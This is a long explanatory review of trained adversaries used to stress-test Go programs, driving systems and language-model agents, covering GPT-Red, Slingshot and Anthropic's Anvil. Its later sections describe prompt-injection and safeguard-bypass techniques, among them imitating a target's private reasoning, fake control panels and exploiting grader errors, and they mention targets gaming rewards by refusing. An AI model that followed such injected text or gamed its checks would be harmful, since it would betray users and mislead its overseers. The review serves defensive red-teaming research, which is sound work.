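| KataGo, December 2023 | gift of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds, final adversary | ring | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
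| After nine rounds, separate adversary | ring | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The compute figures include the training of any earlier adversary that the new one started from, so they overstate the compute needed to break a repair. The adversary that beat the May 2024 version of KataGo took 3,671 days on one graphics processor, but 3,378 of those went into its predecessor. The other 293 days are less than 1% of the 41,511 that went into that version of KataGo. The figure for the transformer is high because Tseng and colleagues trained that program only briefly.

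In the gift attack, which does not involve rings, KataGo gives up two stones for no reason. A rule against repeating an earlier position then stops it from recapturing, which brings one of the adversary's dead groups back to life.

The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. After the nine rounds, the separately trained adversary won only 4% of games when the program used 4,096 visits instead of 512. But the training also made the program weaker at ordinary Go. The undefended 2022 version of KataGo beat the trained version in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

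The transformer's losses show that a program can have this weakness without a convolutional network. Wu's other point, that rings are rare in training games, could still explain the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program meets only an opponent with the same blind spots. Most of their adversaries started from earlier ones that already attacked rings, and unsurprisingly did the same. The separate adversary in the table is better evidence because it started from a version that had not yet learned to use rings, and it still learned to use them.

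Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. On 24 of Wang and colleagues' recorded games, this lowered the attack's estimated chance of success from 70% to 24%. But the recordings contain a known attack, and Tseng and colleagues had found known attacks fairly easy to defend against. An adversary trained against the new network would be a harder test.

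Retraining had similarly limited success with the robots. After Gleave and colleagues trained the runner against the adversary, that adversary's share of wins fell to about 10%, but new adversaries won at least as often as the first had before retraining. They won by lying down where the runner would trip over them, so retraining had at least removed the easiest way to confuse the runner.

### How well the four reasons hold up

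The best-supported explanation is that a trained adversary learns from the target's actual responses. The random and limp blockers also behaved strangely, but they almost never won. Wang and colleagues also wrote simple Go attacks by hand, such as playing only around the edge of the board or mirroring the opponent's moves. These hardly ever beat the patched KataGo, even when it played without search.

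Trained adversaries also do worse when they switch targets, which suggests that they exploit specific weaknesses rather than win through general skill. An adversary trained against KataGo's strongest network did worse against an older, weaker one. When Wang and colleagues trained their ring adversary further against the repaired KataGo, its win rate against the unrepaired version fell from 97% to 56%. Ordinary matches can therefore miss a weakness. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), agents for a card game were closely matched against each other but 28 points apart against an opponent trained to beat them, although each figure came from a single training run.

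The ring adversary found KataGo's weakness more because all its training games were against KataGo than because it played so many. It played about a million, far more than any person could, but KataGo had played about 57 million against itself and still had the weakness.

People also find surprising failures, with far fewer attempts. Go players already knew of several faults in Go programs, and a member of Wang and colleagues' team had built a position by hand that a human could easily win but that KataGo, playing itself, lost 40% of the time. That position helped inspire the project. In *FightLadder* (2024), trained adversaries won between 88% and 100% of their matches against agents that play the video game Street Fighter, but people also beat these agents "rather consistently" by crouching defensively and kicking low at the right moment. GPT-Red outperformed human red-teamers on prompt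 injection, so a trained adversary's advantage over people depends on the system and on how well hidden its weaknesses are.

Combining many small steps clearly mattered in Go, where no single move in the trap looks dangerous. The adversary learned this trap of more than 100 moves in stages. Early in training, it won by capturing groups that weak versions of KataGo had left open to immediate capture. Halfway through, it was mostly building rings. Near the end, it began making traps that closed several moves ahead, far enough to defeat a program that used search. At each stage, the adversary could already beat some version of KataGo, so it had wins to learn from.

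Without such intermediate rewards, an agent can fail to learn even a short sequence of actions. *FootsiesGym* (2026) describes a simple fighting game with a special attack that requires a player to hold the attack button for 15 steps in a row and then release it while moving forward or back. Random play has about a one in 100,000 chance of producing the sequence. Only one of the agents trained on the game learned to use the attack, and it soon stopped using it.

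The adversary's reward does not depend on playing sensibly, which helps to explain why the blocker lies down. A human tester asked to stop a runner would probably try to stand in its way. Lying down would not work in sumo wrestling, where a wrestler who falls over loses, so the adversary there learned a stable position, kneeling in the middle of the ring. One of its three opponents fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best ordinary wrestlers did.

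In cooperative games, an adversary's freedom to try any behavior can make the results worthless. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes an adversary that shared a coin-collecting game with its target and collected no coins, which brought the target's score to zero whatever the target did. Adversaries that were required to act rationally still found real weaknesses. In a game set in a cramped kitchen, one adversary found that its partner relied on the two always moving around each other clockwise.

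### Surprises inside a space that people chose

The main objection is that people choose the disturbances, build the simulator and define failure, so the search can find unexpected failures only within those limits. Lee and colleagues simulated ACAS X with perfect sensors, so their search could not find failures that depended on a faulty sensor. The first adversary trained against KataGo won by exploiting how one set of rules counts territory, and people had chosen those rules. The search may also find nothing that people would miss. In a study of the ice-hockey game NHL26, the exploits it found resembled those found by human playtesters.

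Even a small set of possible disturbances allows far more sequences than anyone can list. If any of ten disturbances can occur at each of fifty steps, there are 10^50 possible sequences, and a tester who checked one every second for fifty years would get through fewer than two billion. The rules of Go are short and completely known, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used the Go program KataGo, yet nobody had exploited a weakness in it that a beginner could understand.

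There is some evidence that trained adversaries become more useful as the number of possible states grows. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested adversaries that take away some of a player's available moves. The trained adversary was 2.2 times as effective as removing moves at random in a poker game with 50 possible states, and 4.8 times as effective in a version with 5,531. Both are small variants of the same game, so the ratio might not keep rising in larger systems.

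But the space is also too large for the adversary to search fully. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, and a million training games reach almost none of them. The ring adversary found one serious weakness but missed the gift of two stones, which another adversary later found in a newer version of KataGo.

A search also cannot find failures that depend on something the testers left out of the simulator. For example, testers have to suspect that sensor errors matter and add them to the simulator, as Koren and colleagues did. The search can then look for combinations of sensor errors and pedestrian movements that nobody would have thought to try.

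## Trained attackers against language-model agents

An adversary that controls a pedestrian's acceleration can respond to a near miss by trying a slightly larger number, but text can't be adjusted along a numerical scale. Changing one word on a web page may reverse an agent's behaviour or leave it as it was, and nobody can tell in advance which. There are also far more possibilities to search. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 possible messages of 100 tokens, compared with about 10^172 positions in Go.

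Almost all the messages an attacker could send are gibberish. One way to search them is to change a string token by token, keeping the changes that make the target more likely to comply. Wallace and colleagues note that such methods often need many queries and access to the target's internals, and that the resulting strings tend to work poorly on other models. A language model is a more natural adversary because it already writes fluent text and can imitate an email or a search result. Its policy picks each token given the text so far.

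Testers can't rank text attacks by how likely they are, so they limit where the attacker may write, and sometimes how much, and count any attack that succeeds within those limits.

Testers also need a way to recognise success. The clearest sign is a tool call, because a program can check whether the agent sent the money or uploaded the file. When success depends on what the agent wrote, another language model usually has to judge it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest that used both kinds of check. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid this from the user in its final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about 53% of those cases, so 8.5% of attempts succeeded.

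A tool call either happens or doesn't, so a failed attack gives the attacker no measure, such as a miss distance, of how close it came. Some developers give the attacker access to the target's token probabilities, which can show that a failed attack nearly succeeded. Others use a judge model to score the attempt.

### From test questions to attackers that revise

Wallace and colleagues cite *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Perez and colleagues in which one model wrote questions for a chatbot and a classifier flagged offensive replies. Perez and colleagues trained some of the question-writing models by reinforcement learning, and these tended to produce repetitive questions.

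A classifier for offensive replies is of little use against prompt injection, because the attacker may want anything the user does not, even a reply in the wrong language. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) explains that earlier automated methods struggled with indirect injections because no single grader covers all the attacker's possible goals. Its method generates rewards automatically, so that each goal can have its own. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to find attacks on a commercial agent that reads pages, clicks and types in the user's browser.

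Unlike a human attacker, these attackers did not use the reply to one attempt to change the next. GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, learns to do so during training.

### GPT-Red's training loop

Take again the agent that compares hotels for a user. Each round of training has seven steps:

1. The training program picks an environment (here, the hotel task with its files and tools) and one of several target models.
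2. It picks an insertion point, such as the text of one hotel's page, and a goal for the attacker, such as sending the user's files to an outside server.
3. GPT-Red sees the user's latest message and the original page, drafts an attack and tries it on the target as often as its budget allows. It then submits a final version, and the program discards the trial runs.
4. The program checks that the attack stays within the rules.
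5. It inserts the attack into the page and lets the target carry on from there.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the files leave. The target earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the hotel comparison.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The target has to finish its original task, so it cannot earn a reward by refusing everything. If it ignores the attack but gets the task wrong, both the attacker and the target fail, so the game is not zero-sum.

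A trial in step 3 can return the target's whole run, the probabilities the target assigned to each token, and comments from judge models. GPT-Red also has a terminal, where it can write code that tests many versions of an attack at once. In one exercise, the target had to keep a PIN secret, and GPT-Red learned to narrow down the possible numbers query by query.

Wallace and colleagues measured how much revising helps an untrained attacker. They compared independent attempts with attempts made in sequence, where the attacker saw the result of each attempt before writing the next. With the same number of queries, the sequential attacks succeeded on more of the test cases, especially when that number was large.

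### Self-play and scale

Wallace and colleagues tested self-play separately, on direct prompt injections, with a smaller GPT-5-series model as the target. They trained the target against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model with a prompt, the same kind of model that could also query the target, and an attacker that learned alongside the target. Training against the third attacker made the target most resistant to held-out attacks, and did so fastest.

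During self-play, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the target learned to resist its current strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. The attacker first made crude attempts to override earlier instructions. It later wrote text imitating the target's private reasoning, which the target treated as its own. Later versions of the attacker were nearly always better than earlier ones against every version of the target, which suggests that the two models weren't just cycling through old strategies, as learners can when each forgets what it once knew. When only the attacker trained, it became good against that one target and worse against others.

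GPT-Red began with the weights of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model. It trained against a range of earlier models, which made it adapt its attacks to each. Its training environments covered web browsing, email and calendars, software development, and web pages that the target saw only as screenshots. OpenAI does not publish how much computing the training used, but Wallace and colleagues say it was roughly as much as the company used for reinforcement learning on its recent production models. They call it the largest safety training run ever documented. OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally.

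### The comparison with human red-teamers

In the best-known result, GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's own copy of the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

Dziemian and colleagues attracted 464 human contestants with $40,000 in prizes. Contestants saw the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. Before submitting a text, they could test it on the agent and read the response as often as they liked. Over three weeks they made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and submitted a quarter of them for judging, and 8,648 succeeded. Both the contestants and GPT-Red could therefore revise their attacks, but GPT-Red got more information from each trial and could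 automate the trials.

GPT-5.1 also received the fewest human attempts and was included only in the second of the two main rounds. Contestants chose their own models and scenarios, and a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results.

It is not clear what the 13% measures, but it may be the share of recorded human attacks that worked when OpenAI ran them against GPT-5.1. It is probably not the share of scenarios in which at least one person succeeded against GPT-5.1. In the original contest, people broke Claude Opus 4.5 in the fewest scenarios, and that was 13 of 37, or 35%. The 13% also does not look like the success rate per attempt, which was 8.5% for the weakest model. If it is the share of recorded attacks that worked, it understates what people can do, because even a good attack does not work every time. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models,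 and many failed.

Such success rates depend heavily on the number of tries. If each try had an independent 13% chance of success, ten tries would produce at least one success 75% of the time. Real tries are not independent, since some scenarios are much harder than others, but a single recorded attack is still not directly comparable to the result of a long search.

Other results from the same experiment help explain GPT-Red's advantage. When Wallace and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write one attack per scenario without querying the target, it did about as well as the people. Its success rate rose significantly when it could query the target, so part of the gap between GPT-Red and the people comes from interaction, which doesn't require GPT-Red's additional training. The rest comes from that training, since GPT-Red started as GPT-5.5. GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 with the same number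 of queries, and it also tended to make more queries.

A second test supports the same conclusion. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on, applying what they learned in each scenario to the next. They progressed through the easy scenarios at a similar rate, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones. Each attacker had only three runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

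Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than people in every respect, because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it would miss. The contest could not have revealed this advantage. Its organisers fixed the insertion point and goal of every scenario, so it measured only how well attackers wrote the text.

The contestants were inventive even within those limits. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks, which presented the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The contestants' most successful strategy was to imitate the target's private reasoning. Wallace and colleagues present this strategy as a discovery of GPT-Red's, and the contestants and GPT-Red seem to have reached it independently.

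### Training GPT-5.6 on the attacks

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to generate attacks for training its models. It used these attacks in the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6, and had trained earlier models on attacks from weaker precursors of GPT-Red.

Wallace and colleagues checked whether GPT-5.6 had merely learned to recognise the attacks by training it on the less successful half and testing it on the more successful half. They also held back one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case. Grading errors made a perfect score impossible.

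Other results look better. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. It also resisted 95.9% of a set of attacks that imitate the target's reasoning, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1. When GPT-Red repeated the contest exercise with GPT-5.6 as the target, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. This figure is an average over attempts, so it isn't comparable to the 84% for GPT-5.1, which is a share of scenarios. GPT-5.6 also withstood all the recorded human attacks from the contest, and the one apparent success was a grading mistake. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary abilities and no rise in needless refusals.

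GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many ways besides its exposure to GPT-Red's attacks, and OpenAI has not published results for a version trained without them. The small self-play experiment, in which the attacker was the variable, is better evidence that training against a learned attacker helps.

Newly trained adversaries beat the repaired KataGo, which suggests that an attacker trained against the finished GPT-5.6 would be a harder test than GPT-Red. GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, which is a stricter test than replaying old ones, but its training had ended before GPT-5.6 learned to resist it. The published results do not include such an attacker, and they do not cover OpenAI's later models.

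### Slingshot, a small attacker trained on open models

GPT-Red's results come from the company that built both the attacker and the target. In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) of Radboud University trained a far smaller attacker, Slingshot, using models that anyone can download. Training took 156 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors.

Slingshot exchanges messages with an agent that has tools, such as one managing a bank account, to get it to do something it would normally refuse. Slingshot has no tools of its own. Its attack arrives in the conversation rather than in a document, unlike indirect prompt injection. Slingshot receives the agent's replies and shortened tool results, but no probabilities or internal states.

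The reward is (success + coherence) × penalties. Success is 1 if the agent made the forbidden tool call or revealed the secret, and 0 otherwise. A judge model scores the attack's coherence between 0 and 1, which gives Slingshot something to learn from before it has any successes. The penalties halve the reward if the agent refused, multiply it by 0.4 if the agent ended the conversation, and reduce it for gibberish. A failed attack with a coherence of 0.6 that the agent refused earns 0.3, while a success with the same coherence and no penalties earns 1.6. Without the coherence score, the trained attacker succeeded in 58.5% of attempts in the main test instead of 67.0%.

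In that test, the attacker made 100 attempts at each of 41 tasks against the Qwen2.5 agent used in Slingshot's training. Before training, the same attacker succeeded in 1.7% of attempts, even with extensive advice on strategy in its prompt. Among the tasks each version solved at least once, the expected number of attempts per success fell from 52.3 before training to 1.3 after.

Part of this contrast comes from the choice of tasks. Nellessen and Kachman selected the 41 tasks because the untrained attacker almost always failed at them, which guaranteed a low baseline. They also made their tasks by varying the names and wording of a smaller set of scenarios, so some test tasks may closely resemble training tasks. Still, the rise from 1.7% to 67.0% is too large for either factor to fully explain.

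Slingshot was then tested on models it had not encountered in training. The figures below are the share of attempts that succeeded, averaged over the 41 tasks. In the "plain prompt" column, the untrained attacker received the goal and the rules but no advice on how to attack.

| Target | Untrained, plain prompt | Untrained, attack prompt | Slingshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B (trained against) | 0.5% | 1.7% | 67.0% |
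| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1% | 9.5% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 28.3% | 56.0% |
| Meta SecAlign 8B | 20.0% | 8.0% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.4% | 3.3% | 14.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Slingshot's 56.0% against Gemini is less impressive given that the untrained attacker reached 40.7% with a plain prompt. The tasks were hard for one Qwen agent, but Gemini often did them when asked. Slingshot's advantage over the plain prompt was larger on DeepSeek, at about 32 percentage points. On the last three models in the table, Slingshot did worse than the untrained attacker with an attack prompt. It had learned to write short, forceful commands, which two of those models refused almost every time and Llama refused more often than before.

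Slingshot succeeded more often against Meta SecAlign, which was trained to resist prompt injection, than against the Llama model SecAlign is based on, where its success rate was 11.5%. Nellessen and Kachman suggest that defending against one kind of attack may weaken a model against others. But they ran SecAlign without the separate channel for untrusted text that its defence relies on. SecAlign also complied with the plain prompt in 20.0% of attempts, compared with 0.4% for the Llama model, so it may simply have been more compliant to begin with.

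Dziemian and colleagues found a different pattern with attacks written by people. The 44 attacks in their collection that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest target, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken the much weaker Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus. A tester who can train against only one target would probably learn more from a strong one, provided the attacker succeeds often enough to learn. Nellessen and Kachman addressed this difficulty by running half the training against a version of the agent that was not instructed to be vigilant.

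### Agents that search without being trained to attack

GPT-5.5's success with queries raises the question of whether training a dedicated attacker is worthwhile. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that an automated system had done better than people at getting past the company's biological-weapons safeguards. These include classifiers, separate models that screen users' questions and the main model's answers. Across the 24 combinations of eight test questions and three generations of classifiers, the system found a more serious breach than the best human submission in 23 and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, whereas the public bounty programmes had run for weeks or months.

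智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's announcement, describes Anvil, a system in which several copies of Claude attack the same target in parallel. Each copy reads the target's replies and decides what to try next. Researchers can suggest opening strategies, such as spreading a request over several messages. Anvil relies on Claude's general ability to reason and use tools, so Anthropic does not have to train a separate attack policy.

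In a test of cyberattack safeguards, Anvil broke through in all 24 combinations of task and model, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours for each. Outside experts tried 22 and reported success in 11, but in nine of those they broke the rules by using a less protected model for part of the work. In another test, which aimed to make a model reveal its hidden reasoning, Anvil got its first serious leak after 435 requests, and the experts got theirs after about 102,200. The worst leaks each found were about equally severe.

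Anthropic also compared the strategies by having Claude sort samples of the human and Anvil attacks on the biological safeguards into 54 kinds. Both people and Anvil used 30 of them, only people used 18, and only Anvil used six. Anvil scored higher on average in 21 of the 30 shared kinds. In these samples, Anvil carried out familiar attacks better and people tried a wider range, which supports Wallace and colleagues' caution about GPT-Red. Another way of sampling or sorting the attacks would give somewhat different counts.

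Anvil can also test a repair against an opponent that adapts, which can reveal weaknesses that recorded attacks miss. As Anthropic improved the classifiers that protect hidden reasoning, the share of recorded attacks that got past them fell from 31.5% to 0.4%. Anvil could still get through, but it needed more requests. For Claude Opus 5.5, the number of requests by which half of the sessions had produced a serious leak rose from 2,631 to 9,003.

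Nobody has published a test of Anvil against GPT-Red, and the two had different targets, goals and human opponents. The closest substitute is the comparison between GPT-Red and GPT-5.5, where training helped most on the hard scenarios. Slingshot gained far more from training, but it started from a model with only seven billion parameters that was a poor attacker. A general agent improves whenever its underlying model does. 智东西 reports that Anvil usually broke through more often with a stronger Claude. A trained attacker must be retrained to benefit from a new model, but it uses fewer tokens per successful attack, which matters to a developer who wants many attacks for training.

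Good tools help attackers, whether or not they are trained. An earlier Anthropic system could rewind a conversation and try again, but it had no tool for probing the classifiers' scores. It completed 75 of 124 cyberattack tasks, while Anvil completed 118 on a similar budget.

Outsiders would find it hard to copy Anvil with a publicly available Claude. When Anthropic left the attacking model's safeguards on, the safeguards blocked 97% of the sessions, most at the first request. Nellessen and Kachman didn't face this obstacle because they trained Slingshot from an open model on hardware they controlled.

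## What the reward counts as a failure, and how the search exploits it

Slingshot's reward gave 1 point for a successful attack and up to 1 more for coherence. Before penalties, a perfectly coherent attack that failed therefore earned as much as an incoherent one that worked. Nellessen and Kachman included coherence only to help the adversary succeed, but training increases the total reward, regardless of which term it comes from. The attacks an adversary finds therefore reveal real failures only to the extent that the reward measures them.

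### Choices in the reward

The simplest reward is 1 for a failure and 0 for anything else. An adversary can't earn this reward by faking a near miss, but one that never succeeds gets the same score for every attempt and learns nothing. Slingshot could learn from this reward because the untrained attacker already completed its training tasks in 6% to 20% of attempts. Its progress still levelled off earlier than when it also earned points for coherence, and its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on the test tasks was 63.6%, compared with 80.4% with those points.

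A graded reward gives the adversary partial credit for getting closer to a failure, as the miss distance does for vehicles. For harmful text, Wallace and colleagues use a rubric that measures how close the target's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. The adversary can improve a graded score without exposing any fault in the target. For example, a pedestrian can reduce the miss distance to almost nothing by walking up to a stationary car.

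Adaptive stress testing includes likelihood in its reward, which guards against absurd scenarios. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (2024) describes a hostile driver that could brake, accelerate and steer excessively, and so caused odd crashes, such as cars meeting rear to rear. Once its training accounted for how people drive, it caused only types of collision that the researchers considered natural. But an ordinary movement can still cause a crash that the other driver cannot prevent.

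A penalty only lowers the reward, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. Slingshot's penalty for gibberish removed at least 80% of the reward from messages that a few simple tests flagged as repetitive. Without the penalty, the attacker often repeated its demand until it reached the 1,024-token limit, but with it, the attacker settled on messages of about 70 tokens. Some designers instead give an illegitimate attempt no reward at all.

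### Crashes that no driver could have avoided

The original adaptive stress testing method kept finding crashes such as a pedestrian walking into a stopped car. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues therefore counted a crash only if the car had broken a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. If everyone on the road obeyed these rules, nobody would collide.

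The rules define a safe distance between road users. For a car travelling at speed v₁ behind something moving in the same direction at v₂, it is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here ρ is the response time, a is the greatest acceleration the rules allow, b is the braking they demand of the car behind, and B is the hardest braking available to whatever is in front. The simulated car reacted instantly, so the researchers set ρ to zero. They set b and B to 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity. At 25 miles per hour, the car then needs about nine metres between itself and a pedestrian standing in its lane.

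A similar formula gives the safe sideways distance. A situation is dangerous when the distances ahead and to the side are both too short. The car must then brake at 0.7 g or harder if the distance ahead became too short last, or stop moving sideways if the distance to the side did. Any time step in which the car fails to do so counts as improper.

The new reward uses f, the share of time steps in which the car behaved improperly. A crash counts as a failure only if f exceeds a threshold that the testers choose. The reward also uses f instead of the miss distance to guide the search, on the assumption that a car that misbehaves for longer is more likely to crash. However, the published formula penalises a run without a qualifying crash by a constant plus a multiple of f. This would steer the search away from misbehaviour, so the f term appears to have the wrong sign.

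Corso, Du and colleagues trained one adversary with each reward in a scene with a single pedestrian, and sampled 1,000 runs from each adversary. Under the original reward, the car was not at fault in most crashes. In one, the car slowed down and the pedestrian walked into its side as it passed. Under the new reward, the car behaved improperly in every crash, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. In one, sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it, a fault that engineers can work on.

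The rule can excuse too much. If a pedestrian steps sideways into the path of a car that is already within nine metres, the rule requires only that the car not move sideways. A car that drives straight on without braking therefore counts as behaving properly, even though braking would at least soften the impact.

A separate experiment rewarded failures for being unlike earlier ones. To compare two paths, the researchers cut each into n segments, found the centre cᵢ of each segment, and averaged the distances between matching centres:

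D = (1/n) Σ |cᵢ − c′ᵢ|.

The reward for a new failure is proportional to its average distance from the best failures found so far, whereas the original method gives every failure the same reward. An unlikely failure on a new path can therefore score higher than a likely one on a familiar path. The test scene had two cars, one following the other towards a crosswalk, and a pedestrian on each side. Each search returned 25 failures after the same number of iterations.

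| What happened | Original reward | Reward for unfamiliar paths |
|---|---|---|
| The first car drove too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| A pedestrian walked too close to the first car | 25 | 15 |
| The second car drove too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

With the original reward, the search found one kind of failure 25 times, which the car could not have prevented. With the reward for unfamiliar paths, it found ten failures of two other kinds, both of which may reveal faults in the cars. It still found 15 in which the pedestrian was at fault, because this reward measures where people and cars went, not who was to blame. The researchers left it to future work to combine this reward with the blame rule.

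*FREA* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2024) tests whether any driver could have avoided the crash, whereas blame depends on what the car did. The method trains a network on recorded runs of several driving programs to estimate the feasible region, the set of situations from which the car can still keep a safe distance from others. The hostile vehicle receives its usual reward only while its target stays inside this region. If the target leaves, the training pushes the hostile vehicle to let it back in.

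At the junctions of one simulated town, an adversary without this limit had a collision rate of 37.5%, compared with 5.0% for the limited one. In a second town the rates were 30.0% and 5.7%. Another version only subtracted a fixed penalty whenever the target left the feasible region. Its rates in the two towns were 11.3% and 24.3%, so the adversary often forced the target out of the region despite the penalty. These figures don't show that every crash the limit prevented was unavoidable. Chen and colleagues found that the estimated region shifts with the training settings, mainly because they had too little data. *SaFeR* (2026) builds on the same idea of a feasible region.

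Other researchers check each crash after it happens. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) counts a collision as avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the last two seconds, the car had five metres of free space beside it or more clear road ahead than it needed to stop, which is about 11 metres at 25 miles per hour. This test counts too many collisions as avoidable. If another vehicle swerves in half a second before impact, the collision still qualifies because the road was clear a second earlier, when the car had no reason to brake. The researchers treat the result as weak evidence that the driving system is at fault.

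*RiskStage* (2026) describes a stricter test that keeps a crash only if a search finds a combination of speed changes and sideways movement that would have prevented it without hitting anyone else. The evasive action can begin only after the hostile vehicle has started its manoeuvre. However, the search uses information about the rest of that manoeuvre, which a driver would have to guess.

### Errors in the judge

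A language-model attacker can also earn its reward when the target has done nothing wrong, if the grader makes a mistake. In one of Wallace and colleagues' training tasks, the target's instructions forbade emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grading program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues call such attacks edge cases and say their attackers commonly use them.

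One training run produced an attacker that specialised in edge cases, and OpenAI uses its attacks as one category when comparing GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.1. The newer model could score better in that category partly because it has learned what the grader accepts.

These tasks expand on *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a collection designed to make grading errors rare. Each task has its own short Python program as a grader, because an attacker in training can learn to fool a language model judge. The attacker may write only a low-priority message, so the correct outcome depends entirely on the high-priority instruction, and developers can write the grader before any attack exists. They ran each grader on sample answers that should pass or fail, dropped the graders that got these wrong, and reviewed the rest by hand. A grader can pass these checks and still misgrade a reply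 in Chinese if the samples didn't include one.

Guo and colleagues also kept the tasks easy so that an attacker couldn't win by making the work itself too hard, for example by turning a small counting problem into one with thousands of words. Attackers in the GPT-Red project still found a way to do this. One asked for a data structure nested at least fifty levels deep, so that the target would lose track of the brackets and produce invalid output even though it was trying to follow its instruction to keep the output valid.

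The target can also exploit its own reward by refusing whenever a password comes up. To prevent this, the collection includes tasks in which the password is public and a refusal counts as a failure.

In GPT-Red, invalid attacks earn zero reward, and a mixture of ordinary programs and language models checks whether each attack is valid. Some checks require the attack to match the format of the tool result it replaces, or to stay under a length limit. An attack that replaces an image must preserve the facts the user needs. When the goal is to obtain harmful text, one further filter rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation, since the answer would add no new information. Another rejects conversations that don't resemble something a user might plausibly write. Wallace and colleagues judged their checks highly effective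 after a qualitative review.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how unreliable language models can be as judges of free-form answers. The researchers attacked four open models and had people label 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases, or 22%, although its text gives that share as 78%. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these answers. Even when the judges nearly all agreed, they were sometimes wrong.

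The sample leaves out plain refusals, which are easy to recognise, so it makes the judges look worse than they would in general use. But it contains the kind of answer that a persistent attacker will find. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. One of the attacks in the study makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate when scored by the judge, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged answers that people considered harmful. The researchers recommend this correction, and also collecting several flagged answers for each request before counting that request as a success.

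A tool call is much harder to fake than a harmful-sounding answer, which is Nellessen and Kachman's main argument for testing agents instead of chatbots. Their judge model's mistakes about coherence or refusals could still affect what Slingshot learned, but not whether a run counted as a success.

Someone still has to decide which tool calls are wrong. One of Slingshot's tasks was to have the agent send a colleague a message with set wording, which many assistants would do for anyone. Nellessen and Kachman therefore kept only test tasks in which the target had explicitly refused in more than 80% of the untrained attacker's failed attempts. This also removed most tasks the target was willing but unable to do.

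### Failures that exist only in the simulator

A simulator that models a car's sensors in detail and runs its complete driving software is slow. A simpler one is much faster, but some of its crashes come from its own inaccuracies. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, search for failures in the simpler simulator and then try to reproduce them in the detailed one.

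Replaying the same disturbances may not be enough, because a small difference between the simulators can turn a crash into a near miss. The method therefore trains a new adversary in the accurate simulator, working backwards along the failing run. Training starts ten steps before the end, where a crash is close and the adversary has little left to learn. Each time the adversary finds a failure, the starting point moves back four steps, until it can cause a failure from the beginning. Random variation in its actions lets it depart from the original path where the accurate simulator requires different ones.

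If a fixed number of training rounds produces no failure, the starting point moves back anyway. After five such moves in a row, the method rejects the original crash as false. Many false crashes should fail this test early, while the runs are still short and need little compute.

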